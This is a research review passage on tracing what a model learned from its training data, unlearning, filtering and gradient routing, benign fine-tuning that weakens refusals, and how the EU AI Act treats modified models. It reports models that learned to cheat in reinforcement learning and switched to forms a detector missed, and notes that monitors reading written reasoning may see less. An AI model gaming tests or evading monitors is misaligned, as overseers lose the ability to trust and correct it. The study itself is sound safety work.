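Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where they could check which training sentences had taught a model a property. They chose properties that plausibly come from particular examples and whose matching sentences a filter can find, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact about two named things. For each property, they trained one small model on all the data and another on the data without the matching sentences. If only the first model had the property, those sentences had evidently taught it, and a good tracing method should rank them among the most influential.

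On average the methods favoured the right sentences, but their success varied widely. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure in the largest model was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". In one test on facts, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris without France. Deleting such a sentence would do little to help a developer correct the fact.

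The surest check is to remove the suspected examples and retrain the model, but this requires the heavy computation that influence functions are meant to avoid. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for small models of grammar, using about 5,700 hours of processor time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes a larger system, abandons the Hessian. Its tool looks up the training passages most similar in meaning to an output, and the paper states that this doesn't measure whether those passages caused the output.

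Tracing works better on fine-tuning data, partly because retraining on a dataset of that size takes little compute. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the single text $z'$ with a direction in activation space that stands for a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, ranked the examples by their influence on the trait, deleted the top ones and retrained. The trait became substantially weaker in every case. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the trait direction, took 57 seconds per thousand examples instead of 1,161 and often worked about as well as ordinary influence functions.

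Half of the examples in those datasets were bad by design. Removing traits is harder with real post-training data. Engels and Nanda often failed to remove traits from Gemini by deleting the examples that displayed them. A ranking gives a developer candidates to test, but testing one candidate from the pre-training data can mean repeating months of training, so most will stay untested.

### Unlearning

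If developers can't find the source of some knowledge, they can try to train it out of the finished model. *Unlearning* methods divide text into material the model should lose and material it should keep. In its simplest form, the training lowers

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{keep}}-L_{\text{remove}}$$

The minus sign makes gradient descent raise the loss on the unwanted text, while the first term holds down the loss on everything else. The developer chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two. The loss on a token has no upper limit, so this training can keep worsening the predictions until it damages the rest of the model. MaxEnt instead trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted text, which gives training a definite endpoint. *Circuit breaking* trains small adapters to turn the activations for unwanted text at right angles to their original directions and leave those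 for other text unchanged.

Unlearning methods can work well, judged by the model's answers, but further training often restores the knowledge, sometimes even when the training text is unrelated. Because a model that never had the knowledge can also learn it from new data, an unlearned model should be compared with one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using small models trained on Wikipedia. After one well-known unlearning method, a model needed 50 steps of training to predict biology articles as well as it originally had, while models that had never trained on those articles needed 325 or 350.

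The difference shows that unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge. It was still in the weights, and a little training brought it back into the model's output. This fits Donoway and colleagues' finding that drawing out an ability takes far less information than teaching it.

Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and controls any further training, but it offers much less protection once the weights are public. Fast relearning is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, while slow relearning only shows that one attempt to recover it failed.

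### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model by removing related text from its training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. Pre-training used 500 billion tokens per model, and mid-training used 50 billion.

Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for technical terms from a list, and passed more than 90% of the documents without further review. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then select which of the remaining documents to exclude. The researchers also tried excluding everything the word list caught, which removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation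 used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side and had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

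The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, holding up through as many as 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

Still, 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run such training could run more of it. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The models were also fairly weak, had no post-training, and were tested only on factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show what a filtered model could do in a long task.

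A clearer limit of filtering is that the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked certain facts, but they could read about biology and reason from what they read. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore recover much of what its developers left out of its training data. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the combinations withstood every attack.

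O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the excluded papers with errors and added the results to mid-training, expecting to make the true facts harder to learn. This did not help, and the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

It also matters that the filter removed a whole subject, because removing a single fact can have little effect. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every Wikipedia sentence that named both parts of a fact, along with many that named only one, the share of facts their model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model had to rank the right answer above a few to several dozen others, so it could sometimes succeed by using related facts and how common each answer was.

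### Knowledge with good and harmful uses

Much of the knowledge that developers might want to exclude is also useful. A vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses change, and a company's security staff need to know how intruders break in. Filtering withholds this knowledge from everyone who uses the model.

The filters are also imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. A higher threshold for flagging would spare more harmless text but miss more unwanted documents. Some documents can't be sorted correctly as a whole, because one paragraph of a medical article may be useful to any doctor and the next may be sensitive.

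A company could train several models, each without a different subject, and give each group of users the one that suits it, but training five would cost about five times as much as training one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could instead leave the sensitive facts out of the weights, keep them in a database, and connect the database only for users it trusts. This would rely on a filtered model's ability to use facts supplied to it, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

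### Confining a subject to part of the network

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a model learn a sensitive subject but tries to confine that knowledge to chosen weights. Before training, the developer reserves some weights for the subject. During training, text labelled as being about the subject changes only the reserved weights. Afterwards the developer can set those weights to zero, or keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users.

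The toy model of harmful medical advice shows why this might work. Ordinary training mostly raised the general weight $g$ rather than the medical weight $s$. If medical examples can change only $s$, training can only produce the narrow solution. Setting $s$ to zero then removes all the harm without changing other answers.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *selective gradient masking*. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed the gradients for other weights and let some information about the subject through. Their version calculates all gradients normally, then discards those for the weights that should not change.

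Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method they call GRAM. Each layer keeps its usual large block of neurons and gains a small extra block, or *module*, for each subject. If $h$ is the input to this part of the layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h)+\sum_{i\ge 2}m_i\,E_i(h)$$

$E_1$ is the large shared block and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The table shows what the two methods do with each kind of text.

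| Method | Kind of text | Weights that are active | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Labelled as the subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Selective gradient masking | Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Selective gradient masking | Unlabelled | All | All |
| GRAM | Labelled as subject $i$ | Shared weights and module $i$ | Module $i$ always, shared weights some of the time |
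| GRAM | General | Shared weights, sometimes with one random module | All the active ones |
| GRAM | Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on other text with the reserved weights off prepares the network to work without them. GRAM also occasionally switches on a random module so that the shared weights also work when a module is on. After training, the operator switches on only the modules that a user is allowed to have. With four modules, one trained model can be used in 16 combinations.

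### Removing biology from a small Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues tested their method on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, and compared the result with filtering the training text in two ways. One filter left out only the biology articles, and the other also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

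At any given level of performance on general subjects, the model with its biology weights switched off predicted biology worse than either filtered model. This is possible because articles about medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. The first filter kept those articles, so the model could learn biology from them, while the second, stricter filter removed them and lost the medicine and chemistry too. Masking seems to have partly separated biology from the other material, even within articles that nobody had labelled as biology. Performance on general subjects fell slightly, as if the model had had 5% or 6% less training. The masked model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, as many as the model trained with the stricter filter.

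Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method works when labels are missing, using children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine Spanish to the reserved weights but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With the reserved weights switched off, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network.

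The likely reason is that the labelled text makes the reserved weights good at Spanish early on, so later Spanish text mostly adjusts those weights, with or without a label. Gradient measurements showed this pattern. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, these models are all tiny, and two languages are much easier to tell apart than two branches of science.

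### Measuring separation by the compute ratio

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, since the same increase may mean a great deal for one subject and little for another. Roland and colleagues convert it into an amount of training. They first train an ordinary model $M_0$ on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. The *compute ratio* of another model $M$ on subject $D$ is

$$\text{CR}(M,D)=\frac{s\bigl(\ell(M,D)\bigr)}{s\bigl(\ell(M_0,D)\bigr)}$$

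where $\ell$ is a finished model's loss on the subject and $s(\ell)$ is the number of steps the ordinary model took to reach that loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and had already matched $M$ on virology after 6,000, then $M$ has a compute ratio of 0.6 on virology. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the model keeps and as low as possible for subjects it loses.

In their smallest test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They gave each of four topics, including alien encounters, its own module. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept only one of them. They also tried MaxEnt unlearning, and trained a LoRA adapter for each topic on top of a model that had seen only the general stories. The last column gives the ratio after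 brief further training on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are within the margin of error of filtering's in every column, and it needed one training run compared with five for filtering. MaxEnt's results look reasonable except in the last column, where the removed topics return almost completely.

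The ratio of 0.77 is close to the 0.78 scored by the filtered models, which never saw these topics. Ratios this high are possible without training on a topic because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes the vocabulary and grammar of children's stories, which the other 44 topics teach just as well. No method that keeps the general stories could be expected to bring the ratio near zero.

Roland and colleagues could adjust the balance by changing how often text on the four topics also updated the shared weights. When that text never updated them, the ratio was 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. The shared weights evidently learn something from the four topics that improves the whole model, and complete separation means giving that up.

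### Four specialist subjects and larger models

Roland and colleagues then ran a more realistic test. They trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The general data included papers formatted like the specialist ones, so a module could not gain an advantage just by learning the format.

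GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on both the kept and the removed subjects, and nearly as good as the ordinary model's on general text. Further training again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. LoRA adapters, however, did about as well as GRAM when the model kept only one subject. If every document has a correct label, developers may not need gradient routing. They can train a general model without the sensitive text and then train a separate adapter on each subject.

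When the researchers switched on all four GRAM modules together, performance on virology stayed the same, whereas adding four adapters together made the model worse at every subject. GRAM also removed subjects more effectively when only half of the training data had labels. Its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those two methods have to treat unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights learn the sensitive subjects from it.

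Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the data in proportion, and kept only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because a small model mostly learns general features of language from a specialist text, while a large one also learns the specialist content. This encouraging result suggests that leaving out a subject makes more difference in larger models.

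The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion weights, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion differed from the general pattern, a discrepancy they attribute to their settings. Larger models also seemed to resist relearning better, but every model relearned from the same small amount of text, about half a million tokens in all but the smallest test. That amount is a much smaller share of a large model's training than of a small model's, so the test's design may explain part of the improvement.

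All these tests measured loss on text, not what someone could do with the model's help. They also ended with pre-training, whereas a commercial model would go on to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive that further training. Post-training text that mentions viruses might teach the shared weights some of what the virology module was supposed to hold. A model without the module could probably also use virology facts supplied in a prompt as well as a model trained on filtered data can.

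Within those limits, developers can separate a model's knowledge of a subject from the rest of the model if they can label enough of the data on that subject before training. The known overhead is moderate: a few per cent of the training computation, up to 10% more active neurons, and a more complicated training system.

### Properties that no label marks

Sindlinger and colleagues could test their tracing methods only on properties that a filter can recognise and that come from particular examples. Filtering and gradient routing depend on much the same conditions. Virology meets these conditions fairly well, because most of what a model learns about it comes from a small set of documents with a distinctive vocabulary.

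Reasoning is hard to confine to reserved weights because it appears in so many kinds of text. A court judgment works from evidence to a conclusion, and so does a forum post about why a car won't start. If developers labelled only mathematical proofs, the shared weights would still learn to reason from everything else. If they labelled every text containing an argument, they would have little left to train the shared weights on, and switching off the reserved weights would ruin the model. Even with perfect labels, superposition could be a further obstacle.

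Persuasion is slightly easier to recognise, but an appeal for a good cause and a fraudulent email can use the same techniques, and a model needs to know those techniques to warn users about fraud. Filtering has worked poorly for tendencies like this. O'Brien and colleagues describe two projects that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pre-training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for a tendency, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Tice and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this hypothesis, since a model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout training behaved better than the default after post-training.

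Character traits may have few or no obvious examples to label, as with the extra sycophancy that Olmo 3 gained in preference training. Confining the attention heads that make a model follow incorrect hints would also stop it from benefiting from correct ones.

A trait can be easier to confine if it shows up as separate acts during training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. They added two adapters to each model. Whenever a detector flagged cheating, training changed only one of them, which the researchers deleted at the end.

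The detector recognised only some forms of cheating. When the researchers used it to penalise the model, the model stopped using those forms and learned others that the detector missed. With routing, deleting the adapter removed nearly all the cheating, including the undetected forms, and kept most of the improvement in honest problem-solving. Routing the labelled examples to the adapter seems to have caused learning from similar unlabelled ones to end up there too, as happened with the unlabelled Spanish text.

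A developer can therefore use an imperfect label for a behaviour, as long as it catches enough cases while the model is still learning that behaviour. A simple program can label cheating on a test with a known flaw. Nobody has such a detector for manipulation in ordinary conversation or for a gradual loss of candour. The method also confines only what the model learns while the adapters are in place, and a tendency from pre-training would already be in the underlying weights.

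## Why tests of a general model do not settle how its deployments behave

Researchers usually test a general model with their own prompts and on fairly short tasks. Companies that build products on the model then change those conditions, and often the weights too.

Suppose a clinic and a software firm both start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The clinic wants an assistant that answers patients' questions between appointments. It fine-tunes the model on medical questions, writes a system prompt and adds a tool that retrieves passages from the clinic's guidelines. The software firm fine-tunes its copy on programming examples and lets it run commands and edit files.

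### Which test results carry over

Both companies can rely fairly well on tests that found an ability in the original model, because a short fine-tuning run usually leaves most abilities in place. The clinic's copy may still get worse at programming, and the firm's at medicine. If the original model explained how to make a poison, the knowledge is in the weights, and some prompt can probably bring it out of either product. Tests that found no bad behaviour are a weaker guide, because a model that refused to explain the poison did so for one wording, under one system prompt and before the further training.

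A medical exam score is only a rough guide to how well the clinic's assistant will answer, because the search tool can raise or lower its accuracy. The assistant may answer correctly about a drug that was missing from its training data, or it may repeat a dose from an outdated guideline when the original model would have given the right one. The clinic therefore has to test the model and the documents together. Exam questions also contain every fact needed for the answer, while patients leave facts out and argue with the reply.

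In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the base version of this model followed wrong hints far more often after a few ordinary turns of dialogue. A score from single questions may therefore not predict how the model behaves at the end of a long conversation with a worried patient.

A coding benchmark usually checks whether a program passes tests. The software firm also needs to know whether its assistant deletes the wrong files or follows instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page. Good behaviour in chat doesn't guarantee good behaviour with tools, since Anthropic found that safety training based almost entirely on chat left gaps when Claude had tools.

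Products can also affect one another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient. Another vendor's system monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. An update that makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients could make the alarms worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

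OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. A company that monitors its product by reading the model's written reasoning may therefore learn less from it after switching to a newer model.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

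The software firm has the most reason to distrust the original model's refusal rate. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They used five ordinary datasets, none meant to teach harmful behaviour, and trained each version on only 1,600 examples. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests, and another AI model judged whether it complied.

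In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The table shows how often two of the models complied after LoRA fine-tuning. Each range covers three training runs that differed only in their random settings.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.3% | 2.8–3.5% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 1.0–1.4% | 1.4–3.8% |
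| Programming instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 35.8–42.7% | 23.3–33.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 34.4–59.0% | 24.7–26.4% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 34.0–57.6% | 24.7–32.3% |

If the clinic trained its copy on exam questions like these, the copy would probably still refuse nearly everything the original refused. The software firm's copy might comply with more than a third of harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on the programming or general instructions weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and Llama then complied with 53% to 84% of harmful requests.

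The type of data isn't a reliable guide to the risk, however. Training on school mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on the same dataset substantially damaged the safety of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although that model's refusals stayed intact in Cao and colleagues' experiments with the dataset. Differences in training settings or test questions may explain the conflict. Even with the same model and data, Cao and colleagues' runs differed by up to 26 points, so a company has to test the copy it will deploy.

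Cao and colleagues also investigated whether the models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. For each original model, they trained a *probe*, a simple formula that reads from the activations how harmful a request is. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how well it separated the two kinds of request by

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

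where each $\mu$ is the average probe score for one kind of request and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a kind. If the averages are 5 and −5 and the spread is 2, the separation is 5. If the harmful average then falls to 0 and the spread doesn't change, half of the separation remains.

At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful and harmless requests about as well in every fine-tuned version as in the original. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals typically kept 38% of the separation, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model complied with had moved furthest. The models therefore still represented the harm when they processed the request, but this representation had less effect where the answer began. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues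 that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals at the output.

This is strong evidence that the models hadn't forgotten what was harmful. It doesn't show that the change just before the answer caused the compliance, because Cao and colleagues didn't intervene on it. They also didn't test reinforcement learning. On requests from other sources, the probe was less accurate and kept less of its separation at the request itself.

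### Biases that begin in pre-training

Some defects come from the general model and can persist through different kinds of fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied *cognitive biases*, systematic errors of judgement that people also make. To test for one such bias, anchoring, they asked a model how much it would allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

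They fine-tuned each of two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and on the other's. Three runs of each combination gave 12 models, which they scored on 32 biases. They treated each model's scores as a point and measured the distances between the points. Models with the same pre-training were on average 11% closer to each other than to the rest, while models with the same instruction data were only 4% closer. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned.

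These differences are modest. OLMo and T5 also have different network designs, so not all of the effect need come from their pre-training data.

Fine-tuning could still override a base model's result on a particular bias. One test measured *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their developers' original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the models' instruction data, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive. They infer that pre-training left a hidden tendency and fine-tuning brought it out. If so, a company could test a base model, find almost no bias and still get a biased product after fine-tuning.

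Training can also remove much of an inherited bias. Gupta and colleagues found that post-training made Gemma 2 9B much less likely to follow wrong hints in plain text. But a clinic that trains a model on medical questions has no particular reason to expect the same improvement, because its data may not affect the bias.

### Errors shared between products

Homogenisation can make different products err on the same cases. Suppose two employers' screening tools each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. A suitable applicant to both employers has a 1% chance of being rejected twice if the tools' errors are independent, and a 10% chance if the errors are identical. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that measured how far separate systems with shared pre-trained components exclude the same people.

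Shared errors also limit what a company gains by having copies of a model check one another. If the errors of $N$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents that use the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4. In the experiment, a market of ten agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% that one agent achieved alone.

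Buying models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar preference training.

Some of this correlation would appear even between good forecasters with nothing in common. Suppose two of them correctly judge that each of many unrelated events has a 30% chance. Both are 0.3 too high whenever an event doesn't happen and 0.7 too low whenever it does, so their errors match perfectly without any shared flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. The figure for the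 three companies' models is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw.

### Legal responsibility for a modified model

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market is the model's *provider*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that the most advanced models, those trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, pose *systemic risk*. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents.

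The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a computation threshold. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

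The new provider's duties, such as documenting the new training data, cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the new provider takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

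Another company would become the provider of a modified Olmo 3 7B only if it used more than about $8\times10^{22}$ operations to modify it, enough to train all the model's weights on 2 trillion tokens. Even if each of Cao and colleagues' 1,600 examples contained 1,000 tokens, a training run like theirs would use less than a millionth of that computation. The clinic and the software firm would both remain far below the threshold.

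They could still have duties because of what their products are for. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a *high-risk system* because it has given the system a new purpose, even if it makes no technical changes. The clinic's assistant could also fall under the high-risk rules if it counts as a medical device. A programming assistant for the firm's own developers probably wouldn't, although programming data weakened refusals far more than medical questions did.

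A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Mayer Brown. The changes it describes do not alter the one-third test.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can change its approach to modified models without new legislation, because the guidelines aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

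### The case for a simple threshold

The main argument for the one-third test is that a company can apply it before training. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models and small modifications should not bring undue burdens. If any noticeable change in behaviour counted, almost everyone who fine-tuned a model would become a provider.

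Computation is also a reasonable proxy for the amount of new training data, which matters for documentation and copyright. The European Commission measures computation relative to the original model because training on the same data takes more computation when the model is larger.

The threshold is a poor proxy for changes in behaviour. The Commission plausibly expects modifications above it to change a model significantly, but smaller modifications may do so too. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with 6,000 examples, and a 26-byte adapter was enough to bring out strong mathematical ability.

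The Commission could instead compare the behaviour of the original and modified models directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, describes two ways to do this. One compares the models' abilities, and the other compares their answers question by question. Both require extensive testing, and regulators would still have to decide how much change makes a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues think no objective threshold exists.

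They also know of no technique that can limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. This exposes a weakness in the Commission's reasoning. The Commission makes those who substantially modify systemic-risk models responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of their changes, but the original developer can't reliably foresee the effects of small changes either.

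Regulators could keep the threshold for deciding who has a provider's full duties, and separately require companies to repeat a short set of safety tests after any fine-tuning. Testing refusals could take little work. Within each model family that Cao and colleagues tested, the probe reading just before the answer ranked the fine-tuned versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, without the models having to write any answers. This check would have flagged the software firm's copy, but only because someone already knew to test for refusals.
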